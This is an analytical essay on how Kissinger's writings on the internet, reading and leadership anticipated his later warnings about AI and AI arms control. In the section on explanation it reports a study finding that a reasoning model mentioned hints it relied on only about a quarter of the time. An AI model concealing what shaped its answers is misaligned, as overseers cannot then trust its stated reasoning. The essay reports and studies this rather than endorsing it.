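The only psychological experiments Kissinger cites in chapter 9 of *World Order* are in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011) by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. He quotes their statement that people forget what they expect to find externally and remember what they expect to lose. From this he infers that the internet diminishes historical memory. In *Leadership* he says only that the incentives to remember "seem to weaken".

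Sparrow and her colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared. After hard questions they were slower with words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that they were already thinking of computers. In the second, 60 people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased later recalled about 30 per cent of the statements, while those who expected it to be saved recalled about 20 per cent. Telling people to remember the statements made no significant difference. The third experiment tested recognition instead of recall, and people again did best with statements they thought the computer had erased. In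 the fourth, the computer put the statements in named folders, and people remembered the folder more often than the statement.

Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and this paper was one of the eight that failed to replicate. But they tested only its first experiment, which used coloured words. Hesselmann (2020) tested the same experiment and also found no clear effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) returned to the typing task from the second experiment and found that people remembered saved statements less well if they had reason to trust the computer to keep them. So the finding Kissinger quotes has better support than the paper's reputation suggests, though it depends on that trust. The condition suits his argument, since most people trust search engines to remain available.

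Remembering trivia about ostriches is still very different from remembering history. The participants had no reason to care about the statements, and the researchers tested them within the same session. A diplomat who has spent years on a country remembers its history because he uses it. The experiments support the claim that people remember fewer stray facts when they can look them up, but Kissinger says that forgetting any one fact may not matter. He needs evidence that forgetting many facts adds up to weaker analysis, and none of the four experiments tested that.

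### Reading on screens, and reading less

Research on screens and paper gives him modest support. *Don't Throw Away Your Printed Books* (Delgado and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies with more than 170,000 participants and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was larger when readers had limited time, and it disappeared for stories. But these studies mostly gave people the same text in both forms, while Kissinger's complaint is about what people do on screens instead of reading a book.

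Altamura and colleagues (2023) addressed that question more directly in *Do New Forms of Reading Pay Off?* They combined studies of nearly 470,000 people and compared how much people read on screens for leisure with how well they understood texts. The correlation was only about 0.05, and it was slightly negative for younger pupils. Mol and Bus (2011) had found much stronger links for leisure reading in print. Good readers may simply prefer books, so these correlations don't prove that print makes people better readers, but time spent reading online seems to be a poor substitute for it.

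People are also reading less. Fast Company Middle East cites a 2025 study by researchers at the University of Florida and University College London, which found that the share of American adults who read for pleasure on a given day had fallen by more than 40 per cent in two decades, or about 3 per cent a year. RealClearBooks' *Books and Screens* (2026), though wary of the panic, reports that average literacy in the OECD's latest survey of adult skills improved over the past decade only in Denmark and Finland. *The End of Reading Is Here* reports that nearly 30 per cent of American adults cannot paraphrase a text of several pages or draw inferences from it, and that only 35 per cent of high-school seniors were proficient readers in 2024.

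The decline Kissinger described is therefore real, at least in the United States, though the surveys can't show that screens caused it. They also measure whole populations, while he was writing about a few dozen leaders, who may read constantly even if the public doesn't. The figures are more relevant to his point about publics. If a third of voters can't follow an argument for several pages, a leader gains little by making one that long.

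### Six readers without a comparison group

Kissinger chose six leaders he admired and found that all of them read a great deal. This can't show that reading made them good leaders, because he didn't look at readers who governed badly or at good leaders who hardly read. For example, Stalin and Mao were devoted readers of history. Kissinger wrote in *Diplomacy* (1994) that Ronald Reagan, a former film actor, knew almost no history but had a foreign policy of extraordinary coherence.

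Even among the six leaders Kissinger profiles, Nixon is an awkward example for his argument. Kissinger praises Nixon's "enormous appetite for information" and his long view. Cliffe, in *Henry Kissinger’s whitewashing of Richard Nixon*, sets this praise against Watergate and the human cost of Nixon's policies in Cambodia, Chile and Bangladesh. He also retells Kissinger's story of a 1971 memo in which Nixon told him to describe the president to the press as tough, bold and strong. Nixon was the kind of image-conscious spin doctor that Kissinger says social media produce, decades before social media existed.

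The best defence of Kissinger is that he never says reading is enough. He also requires courage and character, and he treats books as a store of precedents that a leader can use well or badly. This is reasonable, but it weakens his claim, because reading then only helps leaders rather than making them great. Garfinkle's claim that only a book-centred political culture can be reasonably sure of protection against demagogues is harder to defend, because Germany was one of the most literate countries in the world when Hitler took power in 1933, and Kissinger's own family had to flee it.

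### The same complaint about older media

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Kissinger quotes T. S. Eliot's lines about the wisdom people have lost in knowledge and the knowledge they have lost in information, which date from 1934, before electronic computers. Garfinkle concedes in his 2020 essay that a greater share of Americans may be deeply literate now than in 1819, and *The Decline of Everything* (2020) quotes this against him. According to The Tablet's *We Have Become a Digital Culture*, he also admits that the evidence is "elusive" and that digital devices may be creating new mental capacities.

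Kissinger knew this objection and partly accepted it. SuperSummary notes that he mentions similar criticisms of earlier technologies, and he grants that the age of print had drawbacks too. He writes that television helped the American civil rights movement because people feel an injustice more strongly when they see it. In *Henry Kissinger*, an interview for *TIME*, he told Luscombe (2022) that the internet allows a degree of self-education that was inconceivable a few years earlier. His best reply is that the earlier critics were often right about the losses. Writing did weaken the art of memorising long poems, though most people think the gain was worth the loss. Whether the same is true of screens depends on what replaces deep reading, and he doesn't say what that might be.

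His argument is weaker when he endorses Lee Kuan Yew's doubt that a Churchill, a Roosevelt or a de Gaulle could emerge from a campaign run by media professionals. All three mastered the new medium of their day. De Gaulle made his name with a radio appeal from London in 1940, and in 1961 he went on television in uniform to help defeat a revolt by his own generals. Thatcher took lessons to lower her voice. In the July 2022 *TIME* interview, Kissinger called Volodymyr Zelensky, a television comedian who rallied Ukraine with videos filmed on a phone, "a great figure". He added that Zelensky had been less clear about what the world should look like after the war, which fits his theory that visual media favour the moment over the long term, but Ukraine was fighting for survival at the time.

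### Leaders shielded from the public

Brendon, in *Margaret Thatcher As I Knew Her*, complains that Kissinger never acknowledges that his six subjects were, to varying degrees, "ruthless authoritarians". Lee and Sadat repressed their opponents, and a leader who can silence critics will find lonely decisions much easier. This matters for Kissinger's argument about screens, because what he presents as strength of mind may partly be freedom from scrutiny.

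Kissinger's own record shows how much depends on what a leader decides. In July 1971 he flew secretly to Beijing and prepared the opening to China, which publicity might well have wrecked. In the same months, he and Nixon supported Pakistan's military ruler, their channel to Beijing, while the ruler's army killed an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Mathews notes that they secretly kept supplying Pakistan with weapons after government lawyers warned that it was illegal. American diplomats on the scene objected strongly, and in *Leadership* Kissinger still treats their protests as calls for "largely symbolic gestures".

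In Kissinger's defence, he asks for leaders who can resist a daily poll, which is different from asking for leaders who don't face elections. Adenauer, de Gaulle, Nixon and Thatcher all won competitive elections, and de Gaulle resigned in 1969 after losing a referendum. In *World Order*, Kissinger also says order should not have priority over freedom, and that a statesman has to inspire his people to persist. But voters can punish only the decisions they know about, and Americans learned much of what Nixon and Kissinger had said in private about Bangladesh only decades later, from the White House tapes.

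## How far did these books anticipate his warnings about AI?

Only *World Order* (2014) could anticipate Kissinger's warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), because he began publishing them in 2018, before *Leadership* (2022) appeared. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, he describes how his interest began. He writes that three years earlier he nearly skipped a session on AI at a transatlantic conference, but stayed because the speaker was describing a program that had taught itself the board game Go and would soon challenge the champions.

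That puts the talk in 2015, but Fortune (2023) dates his interest to the 2016 Bilderberg meeting. The essay is probably right, because AlphaGo, the program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months before that year's meeting. AI was also on the published Bilderberg agenda for 2015.

In 2019 Kissinger wrote a second *Atlantic* essay with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT, and in November 2021 the three published the book *The Age of AI*. *Leadership* came out the following July. In 2023 he wrote about ChatGPT with the same co-authors and about arms control with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. He also wrote *Genesis* with Schmidt and Craig Mundie. According to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt says that Kissinger finished its last chapter the week before he died in November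 2023. *Genesis* appeared a year later.

### What the 2018 essay took from *World Order*

Kissinger himself connected his concerns about the internet to AI in 2018, when he wrote that the internet age "prefigures some of the questions and issues that AI will only make more acute". Before discussing AI, he condensed chapter 9 of *World Order* into several paragraphs, including its points about personalised search results and the lonely road of the leader. Some of the wording is nearly the same. In 2014 he wrote that the internet favours "values shaped by consensus rather than by introspection", and in 2018 that its values are "shaped by subgroup consensus, not by introspection". The added "subgroup" helps to explain how people can conform and polarise at once, a problem he returned to four years later in *Leadership*.

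But chapter 9 of *World Order* does not discuss AI. It describes computers as storing, sorting and retrieving information, while people decide what the information means. It comes closest to AI when Kissinger remarks that sensors are beginning to anticipate people's thoughts, but he treats this as a matter of surveillance.

### Reason and its successor

The 2018 essay has a list of governing ideas much like the one that opens chapter 9: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. Kissinger put science and technology next in 2014, but in 2018 he is less sure that anything can come next, because people used each of these ideas to explain the world. He asks what will become of human consciousness if AI surpasses the human power to explain the world, and societies can no longer interpret it in terms that are meaningful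 to them.

Kissinger asked in 2014 what purposes inform the new technology, and he returned to that question in 2018. He said the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology, the printing press, then spread, whereas the present has a dominating technology "in search of a guiding philosophy".

The essay's title doesn't fit its list very well. If history and then ideology had already replaced reason as the governing idea, AI can hardly be what ends reason's reign. The title makes more sense if "Enlightenment" means the habit of treating human reason as the judge of what is true. That is closer to the argument of *The Age of AI*, which, according to Nye's (2021) review, warns that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason. In *World Order*, Kissinger worries that people are reasoning less, not that machines will reason better.

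### From finding answers to accepting them

In *World Order* Kissinger warned that people were relying on technology as "a facilitator and mediator of thought". A search engine that finds ten articles about a border dispute is a mediator, since the reader still has to work out what they mean. The 2018 essay describes machines that reach the conclusions themselves. AlphaGo won with moves that no human had conceived. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and within hours played better than any grandmaster. Kissinger feared that people would simply accept such results and so lose their ability to think.

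Kissinger lists three dangers. AI may misunderstand its instructions because it lacks context, as when Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to be friendly, began producing racist messages. It may change how people think even while it does what they want. And it may reach its goals without being able to explain how. Chapter 9 anticipates the second danger but doesn't discuss the other two.

Not all of the essay holds up. Kissinger says that ordinary automation deals with means, while AI "establishes its own objectives". AlphaGo is a poor example, because its designers gave it the objective of winning, and he himself says that winning is the AI's only purpose. He also asks whether people could learn AlphaGo's moves, and they could. Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players had made since 1950 and found that the players' decisions improved significantly after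 superhuman programs appeared. But diplomats often can't find out as quickly as Go players whether a new move works.

His point about explanation has lasted better, even though chatbots now readily explain their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

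### The computer assistant

Kissinger's best-known remark on this subject comes from his July 2022 *TIME* interview about *Leadership*. He told Luscombe that a computer assistant that gives rapid answers was now relatively easy to build. Such an assistant is a wonderful help in any one case, he said, but over a lifetime and through successive stages of education it may produce "an inability to ask the deeper questions". He thought some of the greatest ideas in philosophy and literature had come from the anguish of struggling to understand, and that a helpful assistant might have prevented those ideas.

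This closely follows a passage in *World Order*, where he praised the computer as a tool for making a single decision but added that it "shrinks perspective". The interview came nearly five months before ChatGPT's release, but it wasn't quite a prediction, because an earlier language model, GPT-3, had been writing passable articles since 2020, and *The Age of AI* discusses it.

Kosmyna and colleagues tested parts of this claim in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not quote correctly from their essays, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This supports Kissinger's 2022 claim about assistants but not his 2014 claim about search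 engines, since the search engine group remembered their essays as well as the group with no tools. The study was small, and weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean worse thinking.

Lee and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether trust in AI caused the difference.

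Experiments give stronger evidence. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom had access to AI while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower when they sat an exam without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, improved even more in practice and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

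Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without. Those who asked it to explain concepts did much better than those who let it write the code. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

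People therefore tend to accept a machine's conclusions, and they learn less when it does the work for them. But these experiments lasted from under an hour to a few months, and Kissinger was talking about a lifetime. None of them measured whether people stop asking deeper questions, which would be very hard to measure. The Turkish study also suggests that much depends on how the tool is designed, which supports his idea in *World Order* that the inventors of the new devices could help to repair the damage.

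### One truth or many

In *World Order* (2014), Kissinger feared that personalised websites would give everyone a different truth, and he repeated this almost unchanged in 2018. Chatbots raise a somewhat different problem, because a search engine lists pages for the user to compare, while a chatbot writes a single answer, often without showing its sources. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, quotes Kissinger and his co-authors as writing that nothing has shaken up human thought so much "since the invention of printing". Kissinger had already compared the computer with printing in chapter 9 of *World Order*.

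Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites evidence from John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, that language models tend to narrow the range of popular opinion, whereas social media tend to fragment it. If that continues, Kissinger anticipated the wrong danger in his argument about private truths. He was closer with his other fear in chapter 9, that a few people at the top of business and politics would gain the power to define truth for everyone else.

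A *National Interest* article on why Kissinger was right about AI, summarised in ANS Press' *Kissincer süni intellekt məsələsində niyə haqlı idi* (2026), argues that AI will strengthen a small technological elite, weaken routine and administrative workers, and increase the risk of techno-authoritarian rule. It adds that skilled professionals will become more productive, but a human will still have to be responsible for decisions because a machine can't be jailed or lose its licence. This gives Kissinger's 2018 essay too much credit. In it, he asked who would be responsible for AI's actions, but he didn't discuss jobs, and his warning about small groups with great power is in *World Order*.

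Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman criticised *The Age of AI* from the opposite direction in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They thought the book drew attention away from the few large companies that build and profit from AI by treating it as a mysterious new intelligence. The criticism has some force, because one of the book's three writers had run Google for ten years.

Schmidt influenced Kissinger's later view of AI. Ignatius, in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, describes Schmidt as his guide to the subject. But the main argument was already in the 2018 essay, which Kissinger wrote alone after organising informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities. His co-authors may have made him more hopeful. Schmidt, in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, recalls that the three who wrote *Genesis* felt "fundamentally optimistic"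 about what AI could do for science and inequality, while the 2018 essay gives such benefits little more than a sentence. Kissinger also influenced Schmidt, as a study project he led in the 1950s partly inspired Schmidt's think tank, SCSP.

### From cyber restraint to AI arms control

Kissinger's nuclear work probably shaped his ideas about arms control more than Schmidt did. In May 2023 he told CBS that he was trying to do for AI "what I did with respect to nuclear weapons", which was to call attention to its importance. In November 2022 he had said that without limits on AI, the great powers were in "a mad race for some catastrophe".

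Much of Kissinger's warning about AI continues the cyber argument of *World Order*. In a *Financial Times* column, *US and China must heed Kissinger's stark warnings*, he extended the book's point about the problem of disclosing capabilities to AI. He said Moscow and Washington had eventually shared details of the accuracy and force of their missiles, but the United States and China were not close to understanding each other's AI. Allison (2024) recommends *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which he wrote with Kissinger, as a starting point for learning from the nuclear precedents.

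Disclosure may be easier for AI than for cyber weapons, because a government can tell a rival what a model can do without making the model useless. Developers already publish many results from tests of their models' capabilities. Verification is harder, because anyone who obtains a model can copy it. However, the data centres that train the largest models are difficult to hide.

AI also gives states something new to restrain, because a government with autonomous weapons has to worry about what its own machines will do as well as what its rival intends. In *Leadership*, as The Critic quotes it, Kissinger writes of robots that can "seek their own targets and learn from experience". He also told CBS that AI's speed would make it a problem in a crisis. This extends his earlier complaint about the lost pause for reflection, because a machine might act before anyone could reflect.

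Kissinger did not want the United States to stop building AI weapons. According to Gizmodo, human rights groups objected that these weapons would make war more likely and more violent, and *The Age of AI* rejected the idea that the United States and its allies should halt. He took the same position on nuclear weapons in chapter 9, where he wants the country to keep developing the most advanced nuclear technology while it negotiates limits on using it. But under this policy, each side may take the other's research as proof that it doesn't intend to show restraint.

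### Washington and Beijing

In *Leadership*, Kissinger treats dialogue between the great powers as necessary for the stability of world order and "perhaps the survival of world civilization". He returns to the danger in the conclusion, where he discusses cyber weapons and autonomous AI. In the *TIME* interview, he summed up the ending as saying that the United States and China have a special responsibility to stay in contact to define the danger for each other, and that they should make this a basic principle of their foreign policy even while they disagree about much else. In *World Order*, he had wanted all the cyber powers to talk, and had mentioned China mainly for stealing trade secrets. By May 2023, Fortune (2023) reports, he saw a military clash between the two countries as the greatest danger to peace.

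Ferguson takes up this call in his June 2026 paper. He describes two barely controlled AI races, one between American companies and one between the superpowers, and wants a détente that includes AI arms control, as Kissinger had recommended. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. An attacker with such a model needs only one flaw, while defenders must find and repair them all. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to eighteen months. Models like Mythos make Kissinger's 2014 argument about cyber much harder to separate from his later warnings about AI.

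Ferguson points out that during the Cold War the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. He thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. But a country that is behind may also choose to wait, as the Soviets did, for fear that an agreement will keep it behind. Ferguson is not a detached judge, since he is Kissinger's biographer and, as Smith notes, wrote the foreword to *Genesis*. He also makes the 2018 essay sound more prophetic than it was. He says Kissinger foretold that the Enlightenment's achievements might go the way of the Incas, but Kissinger had only asked whether human history might.

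Others wanted talks but didn't go so far. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* urged the two presidents to put frontier AI at the top of their agenda. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argued that treaties were premature while the countries couldn't agree on the most serious risks, but that they could still cooperate without trust or consensus. He warned that if they dealt only with what they could agree on today, the result might soon be obsolete. Kissinger had accepted that risk for cyberspace in 2014, writing that a framework might not keep pace with the technology.

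The United States and China made a slow start on AI diplomacy. Two weeks before Kissinger died, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

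Kissinger deserves little of the credit. Even during Kissinger's lifetime, Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, said in the South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict* that Kissinger's views no longer had their old influence in Washington. Still, the incident channel is very close to what Kissinger asked for in *World Order*, a way to stop a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis. Limits on the technology itself are further off. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.
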